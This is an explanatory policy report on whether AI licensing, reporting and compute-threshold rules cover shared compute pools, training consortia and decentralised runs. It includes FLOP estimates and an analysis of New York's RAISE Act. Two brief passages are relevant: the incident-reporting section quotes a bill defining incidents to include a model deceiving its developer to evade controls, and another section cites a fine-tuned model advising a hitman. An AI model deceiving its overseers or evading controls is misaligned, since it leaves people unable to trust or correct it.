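# Whether AI licensing and reporting rules should reach shared compute pools and model-sharing consortia

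## What are compute pools and model-sharing consortia, and what could AI rules require of them?

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Leading AI companies own or rent these chips. Universities, public bodies, smaller firms and volunteers can rarely afford that much hardware alone, so some of them join together. A compute pool is hardware that several organisations or people pay for, contribute to or receive time on. A consortium is a set of independent organisations that build or share a model under an agreement, whether or not they set up a joint legal entity. The two often go together, but a pool may never produce a shared model, and a consortium may train on a machine owned by someone else.

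Legislators have mostly written AI safety rules for a company that works alone. They place duties on a developer and assume that one organisation obtained the computing time, trained the model, keeps it and sells it. How such rules should treat a group depends on what its members share and what the rules can require.

### Training compute, weights and fine-tuning

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a model as the set of parameter values or weights that a machine learning process calculates from training data, and that make up a mathematical function from input data to output predictions. The weights are a long list of numbers, and anyone with a complete copy and suitable hardware can run or change the model. Producing the weights of the most capable models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs very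 little.

Developers produce a model by training it. A program makes predictions on a batch of data, measures its error, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington research centres held in 2023, explained that training compute appeals to regulators because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and verify. Later writers have been less sure that it is easy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the operations that produced artificial training data, or those in a run that failed and was restarted from a saved copy. Counting is harder still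 for a group, because different members may have done these pieces of work.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) over a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adjusts the weights for a purpose such as conversation. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, pretrained their model on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion, a little over one per cent as many.

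A little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, cites the finding that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also began advising users to hire a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. So a member that fine-tunes the group's model may end up with a model whose risks nobody else in the group has examined. A draft statute by Ball would make anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the fine-tuned version.

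### Four arrangements

In the arrangement closest to ordinary academic life, members share a computing facility and its costs but run separate projects, and they need not have a model in common. Empire AI, which New York's governor launched in 2024, has ten member universities and research institutes, including Columbia, Cornell and the city and state university systems. According to Empire AI's *Who We Are*, its first machine, Alpha, has supported more than 130 projects in fields from neuroscience to climate science. Its $40 million successor, Beta, started in 2026 with eleven times the training capacity and more than 300 projects in the queue. Columbia tells its researchers to budget for the machine by the service unit, as they might for microscope time.

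Members may instead train one model together. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, built Prelude 9B, a nine-billion-parameter base model. *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*, an article in the Czech outlet Lupa.cz, reports that Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague leads the project, that the firms Aleph Alpha and LightOn take part alongside universities, and that grants cover most of the budget of about 860 million Czech crowns. The group trained the model on 1,024 chips of Leonardo, a supercomputer at the Italian centre CINECA. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* announcement says the consortium published the weights, code and most of the training data under a licence that lets anyone use them. It also warns that Prelude has no refusal behaviour and needs fine-tuning and safety work before it is deployed as a chatbot.

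Companies form such groups too. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, NVIDIA describes a coalition in which it develops a base model with Mistral AI while other members contribute data, evaluations and expertise. Some members of a joint project may therefore supply no computing power.

Training over the internet doesn't require a shared machine. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. Covenant-72B's training was close to the decentralised kind. Each participant kept a full copy of the model on at least eight high-end Nvidia chips and trained it for 30 steps on its own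 share of the data. The participant then calculated the change in its weights, compressed it more than 146-fold and uploaded it. A validator (a program that scores contributions) checked whether the submissions improved the model's predictions and selected which ones to use. Every participant downloaded and averaged the selected submissions, so they all began the next round with the same model.

Peers could join or leave freely, though the hardware requirement shut out most hobbyists. The run was still partly centralised, because the validator determined whose work counted. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, and the validator is the sort of central component they had in mind, since somebody has to set it up and keep it running.

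In the remaining arrangement, closed sharing of finished weights, members receive copies of a model and outsiders do not. Public examples are scarce, perhaps because such groups have little reason to advertise. The nearest example is Pluralis-8B, which contributors trained over 40 days in 2026 on 330 machines, mostly with consumer-grade chips. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system that cuts the model into seven stages and gives each machine only one. They aim to keep the model's value inside the network of people who made it.

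The resemblance is partial, because members of a closed sharing club would each hold a whole copy of the model, whereas contributors to Pluralis-8B each held a fragment. Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, hosts the services that save snapshots of the model during training, so the claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights may be truer of the contributors than of the company.

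Any of these arrangements can take the legal form of a cooperative, an entity that its members own and govern and whose services they use. Universities could own a cluster through one, and contributors to an internet training run could own the resulting model the same way. Kryś and colleagues name collectively owned models as a goal of the decentralised AI movement, though none of the groups above is called a cooperative. A cooperative gives a regulator a legal person to write to, which a loose consortium may lack.

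### The ladder of duties

A regulator might write to such a group about anything from a short notice after an accident to an order to switch the model off. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, contains most of the steps in between but is not law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

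Incident reporting is the lightest duty because it applies only after something goes wrong. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines critical safety incidents to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, loss of control of the model, and certain cases in which the model deceives its developer to get around controls. If ten members each keep a copy of the weights, a theft can happen at any of the ten, and the member that suffers it may not be the one required to report it.

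The next level of regulation requires developers to publish safety documents. A developer publishes a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks, then adds a report on each new model. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have already enacted rules at these two lowest levels, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Registration puts the developer or the model on an official list. Under the scheme that Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed in 2023, a developer would tell the government the model's size, the computing and data that went into it, the tests done and the known risks, and the government would keep this information confidential. The developer would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered before using it, as employers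 check that a recruit may legally work.

An outside audit is more intrusive, since people outside the organisation read its files. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes a bill that would require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also have to retain a verification body with access to unredacted records at any time. The government would license these verification bodies, but not the developers. An auditor of a consortium would presumably need the records of every member that helped develop the model.

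A prior licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Hadfield mentions a 2024 Chinese draft security standard for licensing models that requires a set share of "correct" answers to a bank of questions. The nearest US equivalent is a 2025 proposal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would prohibit deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least a million dollars a day. That condition looks more like a duty to undergo testing than a duty to pass it. Toner and Fist's workshops had placed licences for training among the ideas that regulators were not yet equipped to carry out.

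Emergency suspension is the most severe measure, and a government can hold this power without licensing developers or otherwise regulating them much. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless a new finding justified renewal. Two other federal proposals contain a comparable power: the SAFE AI Act, whose outline was announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

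In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It did so without a dedicated statute. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the legal basis was export control and that the restrictions ran from 12 to 30 June. The suspension was possible because one company controlled access to the models. Hadfield's registry would have a similar effect through customers, who would have to stop using a model once the government suspended its registration. Neither method works well against a true peer-to-peer network, where Kryś and colleagues warn there may be no obvious point at which to intervene.

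### Two kinds of trigger

Every duty needs a trigger, the fact that determines who must comply. A functional trigger is based on what somebody does, such as training a model above a set size, running a large cluster or releasing a model. Banks in the United States, for example, must generally report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars. Toner and Fist cite this rule partly as a warning, because customers learned to split large sums into smaller ones to avoid reports. Kryś and colleagues warn that an AI developer could similarly divide one training run among several cloud providers, which they call compute structuring.

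An ownership-based trigger applies a rule to an actor because of who owns, controls or funds it. For example, a landowner owes land tax whether he farms the land, rents it out or leaves it unused. Hadfield traces official land maps to the state's need to know whom to tax.

Many proposals mix functional tests, which are based on what an organisation does, with tests based on who controls it. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, which is a functional test. The developer moves into the "large" tier, which has heavier duties, if it has more than 50 million dollars in revenue and at least a billion in AI development spending over three years, both counted together with its affiliates (companies under common control). Spending doesn't fit neatly into either category, because paying for research is something an organisation does, but adding its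 affiliates' spending makes the result depend on who controls whom. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to regulate large developers rather than particular models, suggest yearly spending on AI research or computing as the test.

### Four roles, one company or several parties

The choice of trigger often makes little practical difference for a single company, because that company usually has the hardware, trains the model, holds the weights and decides on release. In a group, four different parties can have these roles.

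| Arrangement | Supplies the hardware | Trains | Holds the weights | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Empire AI | The consortium | Each research team | Each team, for its own models | Each team, if it chooses |
| Prelude 9B | CINECA | OpenEuroLLM's members | Anyone who downloads them | The consortium |
| Covenant-72B | The peers | The peers, with a validator selecting | Every peer during the run, anyone since | Covenant AI |
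| Closed sharing of weights | A member or a cloud firm | One member or several | Every member | Nobody, unless a transfer between members counts |

A duty that suits one kind of arrangement may be useless for another. CINECA can count the chips used to train Prelude and the hours they ran, but OpenEuroLLM's members chose the training data and evaluated the result. Empire AI's total computing is spread across hundreds of projects, none of which need be large. An order to stop Covenant-72B halfway through training could have reached whoever ran the validator, but every peer would still have had a full working copy of the model as it was at that point.

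A legislator who wants to cover such groups therefore has to decide which duties should come with supplying the machines, training the model, holding the weights, releasing them, or owning and funding whoever does these things.

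## How large are shared pools and jointly trained models compared with the legal thresholds?

The EU's AI rules use two compute thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the US state laws use one, 10^26. Jointly trained models have passed 10^23 many times. Apertus, a Swiss public model from 2025, reached nearly two-thirds of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of 10^26. None of the finished joint models described below has passed 10^25, but some shared machines could take a model past 10^26 if their operators gave one project the whole machine for several months. Whether the rules should cover joint projects is therefore already a practical question in Europe, while in the United States that depends on how public bodies divide up the machines they own or are building.

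### Two formulas

The first formula gives the size of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts INTELLECT-1, a model that contributors trained over the internet, at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, based on its 10 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens.

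Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's internal blocks, so the formula should count only the parameters in use (the active ones). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project's plan to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 535 billion parameters would give 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above 10^25.

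Which operations count depends on the definition, so the EU's guidance could decide a borderline case. But outsiders can use the formula to check a developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on compute totals that developers report themselves. Open consortia usually publish their parameter and token counts, so their figures are easier to check than those of the leading companies.

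The second formula gives the time a run takes:

training time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in practice they achieve only a share of their peak speed, called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ten thousand H100s would need about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations, and a thousand would need about 7.9 years. Reaching 10^25 would take a tenth as long in each case.

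Newer chips are faster. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), an article in the Russian outlet iXBT, reports that 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each sustained 1.06 × 10^15 useful operations per second. That cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 89 days. At the H100 rate, it would take some 32,000 chips to do the same in that time. Speed also depends on the job. In a test on 512 of the GB300 chips, the rate fell by about 30 per cent when Nvidia lengthened the training sequences from 8,000 tokens to a million. Estimates of training time are therefore accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is usually enough when the thresholds lie ten or a hundred times apart.

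### Public pools

New York's Empire AI is small by these measures. RPI's *Empire AI* lists 192 chips in Alpha and 288 newer B200 chips in Beta, which came fully online in August 2026. Even at the GB300 rate, all of Beta would need just over a year to reach 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

The consortium's next system, Gamma, will be larger. The building is expected to be complete by the end of 2027, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026), and the full system is expected to run in the first half of 2028, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*. Reaching 10^26 operations within a year would take about 3,000 chips at the GB300 rate. At Beta's price of 40 million dollars for 288 chips, they would cost around 420 million dollars, compared with 500 million for New York's whole programme. One project would also have to use every chip all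 year. Empire AI's exemption from New York's frontier law therefore makes little practical difference for now.

Horizon, a machine in Texas, has about fourteen times as many chips as Beta, which seems inconsistent with New York governor Kathy Hochul's description of Beta as the country's most powerful academic AI research computer. *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, reports that Horizon's 4,000 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and GB300) are running. A project using all of them would reach 10^25 operations in one to two and a half months, and 10^26 in nine months to two years.

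Horizon may become part of a much larger pool, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers time on machines other organisations own. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* describes the centre that houses Horizon as a key element of a future NAIRR. NSF, the science agency that leads NAIRR, counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental bodies as partners. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's first machines equalled about 5,000 H100s. If the chips ran at full speed, the time allotted to AI projects on these machines would amount to 3.2 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the 10^25 threshold, and CSET noted that no single project could receive all of it.

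That estimate is out of date because one machine, Summit, supplied almost nine-tenths of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024. The programme has grown since. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. A new operations centre will receive 35 million dollars over five years for coordination and user support, not for a large cluster.

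CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no hardware yet. A consortium is supposed to deliver a framework for it by 1 January 2027, but in August 2026 the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still listed no report. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, the state can't form the consortium until the legislature provides money. A more modest Californian pool, the CENIC AIR network, already works. The San Diego Supercomputer Center counted 1,044 graphics chips in it, spread over more than 20 campuses (SDSC, 2026).

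Europe has larger shared machines. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, explains that hundreds of projects share it and that its designers built it for general science. When a consortium called EUROPA first tested a very large model there, it managed only 90 tokens per second per chip, but it reached about 1,300 after reworking its software. That is 2.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a mediocre rate, but one at which all of JUPITER would pass 10^25 operations in 19 days and 10^26 in about six months.

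Actual awards are much smaller than six months of the whole of JUPITER. In one competition described by LUMI, the Finnish member of the EuroHPC network, four start-ups shared 8 million chip-hours on two older machines. If each chip performed 1.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the award came to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or less than 10^24 per company.

The planned machines are much larger. The EU's AI gigafactories are to have around 100,000 advanced chips each. WWT's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes two systems for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, one with 10,000 Blackwell chips and one with 100,000. At the GB300 rate, 10,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in 109 days and 100,000 reach it in 11, so a training run could cross that threshold using a small part of a 100,000-chip machine. CNAS's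 *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which tracks government AI projects around the world, found more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

### Jointly trained models

BLOOM is an early example of a large jointly trained model. More than a thousand researchers in the BigScience project built it in 2022 using 384 chips of a French public supercomputer. It has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. That would put it above the lower of today's EU thresholds.

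Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would have passed the 10^25 threshold, and several companies already train on more tokens than that. OpenEuroLLM's Prelude is far smaller. A nine-billion-parameter model passes the 10^23 threshold at about 1.9 trillion tokens, but it would need 185 trillion to pass 10^25.

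South Korea's government supports competing consortia, each led by a company. SK Telecom's consortium trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens. The model has 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token, so training it took roughly 2 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

EUROPA may come closest to the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission announced in June that the consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, would build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The version the consortium tested on JUPITER has 952 billion parameters, of which 32.8 billion are active. To reach the threshold, the consortium would have to train that version on 51 trillion tokens, nearly three times Marin's token count.

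EUROPA's computing time might be just enough to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports an allotment of up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. The network's three largest machines have roughly 50,000 chips in total, so 2.5 per cent is about 1,250 chips. At the speed EUROPA achieved on JUPITER, they would perform almost exactly 10^25 operations in a year. Many of the chips are older and slower, and tests will use some of the time, so the finished model will probably stay below the threshold. The margin is still thin enough that the group should work out the expected total before it starts. Domyn's chief executive told Reuters that Europe already has what it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of users.

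Marin shows how little organisation a large run now requires. The project had one full-time employee when it joined Open Athena, a research organisation, and ten about a year later. In that year it went from runs of 10^23 operations to one 25 times larger. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the increase to computing donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, who runs Nvidia, and Lori Huang. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December 2026. Completing a run of that size in three months would take only about 800 chips at the H100 rate.

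### Training over the internet

Kryś and colleagues separate distributed from decentralised training, and they also place training runs on a grid by the number of contributing parties and the number of sites where the chips are located. xAI's Grok 3 had one party and one site, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and many sites, and INTELLECT-1 had many of both. They put a question mark in the cell for many parties at one site because they considered that case hypothetical.

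Public pools come close to combining a jointly owned cluster with a jointly trained model. Empire AI's members keep their chips at one site but mostly train separate models. OpenEuroLLM's members trained one model together at a single site, but on a machine that belongs to others. Nothing technical prevents a group from buying a cluster together and training a joint model on it.

For training over the internet, Kryś and colleagues had evidence only from models of about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on tests than ordinary models of their size. The main advance since then is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on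 nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) puts the number of contributors at about 20 and judges that the model would have pleased a user in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned now.

More computing doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that approved contributors trained over the internet, had used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP when Lidin and colleagues tested it, well past the EU's lower threshold. It scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which random guessing would average 25 per cent.

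Parameter counts can also make a training run look closer to the thresholds than it is. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents the training of a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest such run over the open internet. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it used only 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/150 of the lowest threshold. The run used 48 rented chips in five US data centres, and outsiders could not yet join. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, this is closer to distributed than to decentralised training.

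Training Pluralis-8B used outsiders' machines and took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. About 22 H100s could match that rate, although 330 machines contributed to the run.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a larger model, with a trillion parameters, on the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B. The plan came after the original team had left. So far, the same part of the network has published Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has a hundredth of the planned model's parameters.

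The table compares these figures. For machines, the last column gives the time one project would need with the whole machine to itself.

| Pool or model | Members or users | Chips or FLOP | Threshold it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI Beta | Ten institutions | 288 chips | 10^23 in days, 10^25 in a year or more |
| Horizon | US researchers | 4,000 chips | 10^25 in 1 to 2.5 months, 10^26 in 9 to 24 |
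| JUPITER | Hundreds of projects | About 24,000 chips | 10^25 in 19 days, 10^26 in six months |
| NAIRR pilot, 2024 | US researchers | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP allotted | 10^23 |
| CalCompute | None yet | None yet | None |
| EU gigafactory (planned) | Not yet known | About 100,000 chips | 10^26 in 11 days |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Over 1,000 researchers | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B | Two universities, one computing centre | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 |
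| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM | 1,024 chips | 10^23 if above 1.9 trillion tokens |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom's consortium | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 |
| EUROPA (planned) | Domyn and two Fraunhofer institutes | About 10^25 FLOP at most | 10^23, perhaps 10^25 |
| Marin 535B | Open Athena, with donated chips | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP (planned) | 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 peers at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 |
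| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Orion-100B | One company, rented chips | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | None |

### Will the gap close?

According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs conducted over the internet grew about twentyfold a year from 2020 to 2025, while the largest company runs grew about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025 the internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

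Legal thresholds stay fixed while the frontier advances, so a training run can cross them and still be far behind the leading companies. If growth had continued at twentyfold a year after Covenant-72B, an internet run would do this in 2027, passing 10^25 in the spring and 10^26 around the end of the year. Growth already appears to be slower than that. The trend implies a run of about 4.5 × 10^24 by December 2026, and no model in the table trained by volunteers or paid peers is near that size.

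Two older networks suggest how much computing power volunteers might pool. At its peak, Folding@home, which used home computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that a network with as much money invested in hardware as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10^27 operations. The first figure exceeds the EU's upper threshold and the second exceeds all the legal thresholds. Both comparisons are loose, because Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is a very different workload from AI training, and Bitcoin pays people to take part.

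Training over slow connections also wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites results in which splitting a run across eight sites instead of one reduced performance as much as losing a third of the computing would. If the same pattern held for 10,000 sites, an equally good model would need about six times as many operations. A compute threshold would therefore catch an internet project at a lower level of capability than a company with its own data centre.

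Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to keep their lead for several reasons. Methods that reduce communication let chips be spread across more places, but a training run still needs as many operations, and the companies have far more chips. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 550,000 chips, which at the GB300 rate could in principle reach 10^26 operations in about two days. Companies can also adopt any useful methods from decentralised projects, and use them to link distant data centres when no single site can get enough electricity. The most advanced chips also need very fast memory, which often makes up nearly half their cost and makes them too expensive for most volunteers.

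These reasons are convincing for pretraining but weaker for the training that follows, which Kryś and colleagues think suits scattered hardware particularly well because the machines need to exchange less data. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used the output of more than 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further, although later tests suggested that the result was no better than the original. A group that starts from someone else's published weights may end up with a model far more capable than its own chips could have produced from scratch, while adding only a small fraction of the total operations used to train it.

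## How do American laws and bills treat a group that trains a model together?

American frontier AI laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that no finished joint project has come near. Passing that threshold would not by itself subject a group to most of the duties in the state laws and the main federal bill, which apply only to developers with a lot of money. Legislators wrote the financial tests for companies that sell their models and may have a parent company, but a consortium often has neither customers nor a parent.

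In a hypothetical case, five firms, each with 400 million dollars of yearly revenue, set up a company and take 20 per cent of it each. Over three years the company spends 1.2 billion dollars of the firms' money on a single training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips about seven months. The firms use the finished model in their own businesses, and the company sells nothing. Whether the company is a "large" developer depends on a few words that no court has yet interpreted. The conclusions below are interpretations of the laws and bills, and a judge could read them differently.

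### New York's two-step test

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, first defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition includes a person who "intends to use" that much computing power, so the company in the example becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts the run, months before it passes the threshold.

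The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a group that starts with weights someone else has published must count the original run. If it must, a week of fine-tuning on a large enough open model would make the group a frontier developer. But a frontier developer must also have "used", or intend to use, the required computing power, and a group that downloads finished weights has used none of the power that produced them. The more convincing reading is therefore that the original run does not count, which leaves such a group outside the act.

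At the ownership step, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars of gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The New York State Legislature did not define "control". In ordinary usage, a shareholder controls a company when it can decide what the company does, normally by holding most of the votes, and none of the five firms can do that with 20 per cent. On this reading, none of the company's owners is an affiliate, and since the company has no revenue of its own, it is not a large frontier developer.

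If one firm raised its stake to 60 per cent, it would control the company and its 400 million dollars of revenue would count. The other four firms' revenue still would not, so the total would stay below the threshold. A single controlling owner with 501 million dollars of revenue would make the company large, even though that is about a quarter of the five firms' combined revenue.

A shareholder agreement could complicate this if it requires all five votes for every major decision. Each firm could then block those decisions, and a court might treat that power as control. The company would then have five affiliates with 2 billion dollars between them.

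### Can five firms be one person?

A regulator could also rely on the definition of "person", which includes individuals, companies, joint ventures, syndicates, associations, committees and any "group of persons acting in concert". If the five firms are such a group, the regulator could treat them as one person with 2 billion dollars of revenue, four times the threshold.

A regulator could argue that the group is itself the frontier developer because it trained the model through the company. Or it could accept that the company is the developer and argue that the group is an affiliate, because it owns all of the company and therefore controls it. The second argument is probably easier to win, because the regulator needn't show that the shareholders took any part in the training.

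The company's lawyers would have good answers. The act doesn't define acting in concert. If founding and financing a company together were enough, nearly every start-up with several investors would belong to such a group, and its investors' revenue would count towards its total. The control requirement would then have very little effect, and courts hesitate to read one clause so broadly that another becomes pointless. The lawyers could also point out that the list names joint ventures, so the company, as a joint venture, is a person in its own right and its revenue is still zero. They might add that a group's revenue is only what it earns as a group, which here is nothing.

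The regulator would have a stronger case in this example than with an ordinary start-up, because the five firms agreed on one training run, split its cost equally and kept the model for their own use, while passive investors only provide money. A written agreement to vote together would strengthen the case. New York may not have to wait for a judge to decide the matter, since the act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make implementing rules. That power would seem to cover a rule on how to count a group's revenue.

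The words "acting in concert" matter even more if the firms never set up a company. Suppose they only sign an agreement, and each carries out a fifth of the training on its own chips. Each firm has used 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold, so none is a frontier developer on its own. The regulator can count the full 2 × 10^26 operations only by treating the five firms as one person. Without that rule, a group could avoid the functional step by dividing the work, much as Kryś and colleagues feared a developer might divide a run among cloud providers.

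The phrase fits a training run over the internet less well. Peers can join and leave freely, and they all follow one protocol, but they may have no agreement with each other and may not know each other's names.

The act's geographic requirement is easier to meet. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so it could apply if one member runs the model in a Manhattan office. It exempts Empire AI and academic research at New York's universities, but neither exemption covers the five firms.

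### What changes when a developer is large

An ordinary frontier developer has modest duties in New York. When it deploys a model, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk, and it must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

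A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This quarterly duty would fit the example best, because the five firms use the model themselves and may never release it, but it applies only if the company is a large developer. A court would also have to decide whether use by a shareholder is internal use by the developer, which is easier to accept if the developer is the whole group.

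Penalties widen the difference between the tiers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, even for failing to report an incident, which every frontier developer must do. If the company in the example is not large and conceals an incident, it breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. So for a group with little revenue of its own, the ownership step affects both whether the heavier duties apply and how far the state can enforce the basic ones.

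The act also requires registration. Under section 1428, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must also pay a share of the state's costs of administering the act. The registration requirement differs from a licence because the section gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement.

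The statement gives the developer's names and addresses and three points of contact. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. It can owe 1,000 dollars a day, a small amount compared with the cost of a billion-dollar training run, if it fails to file or to correct false information.

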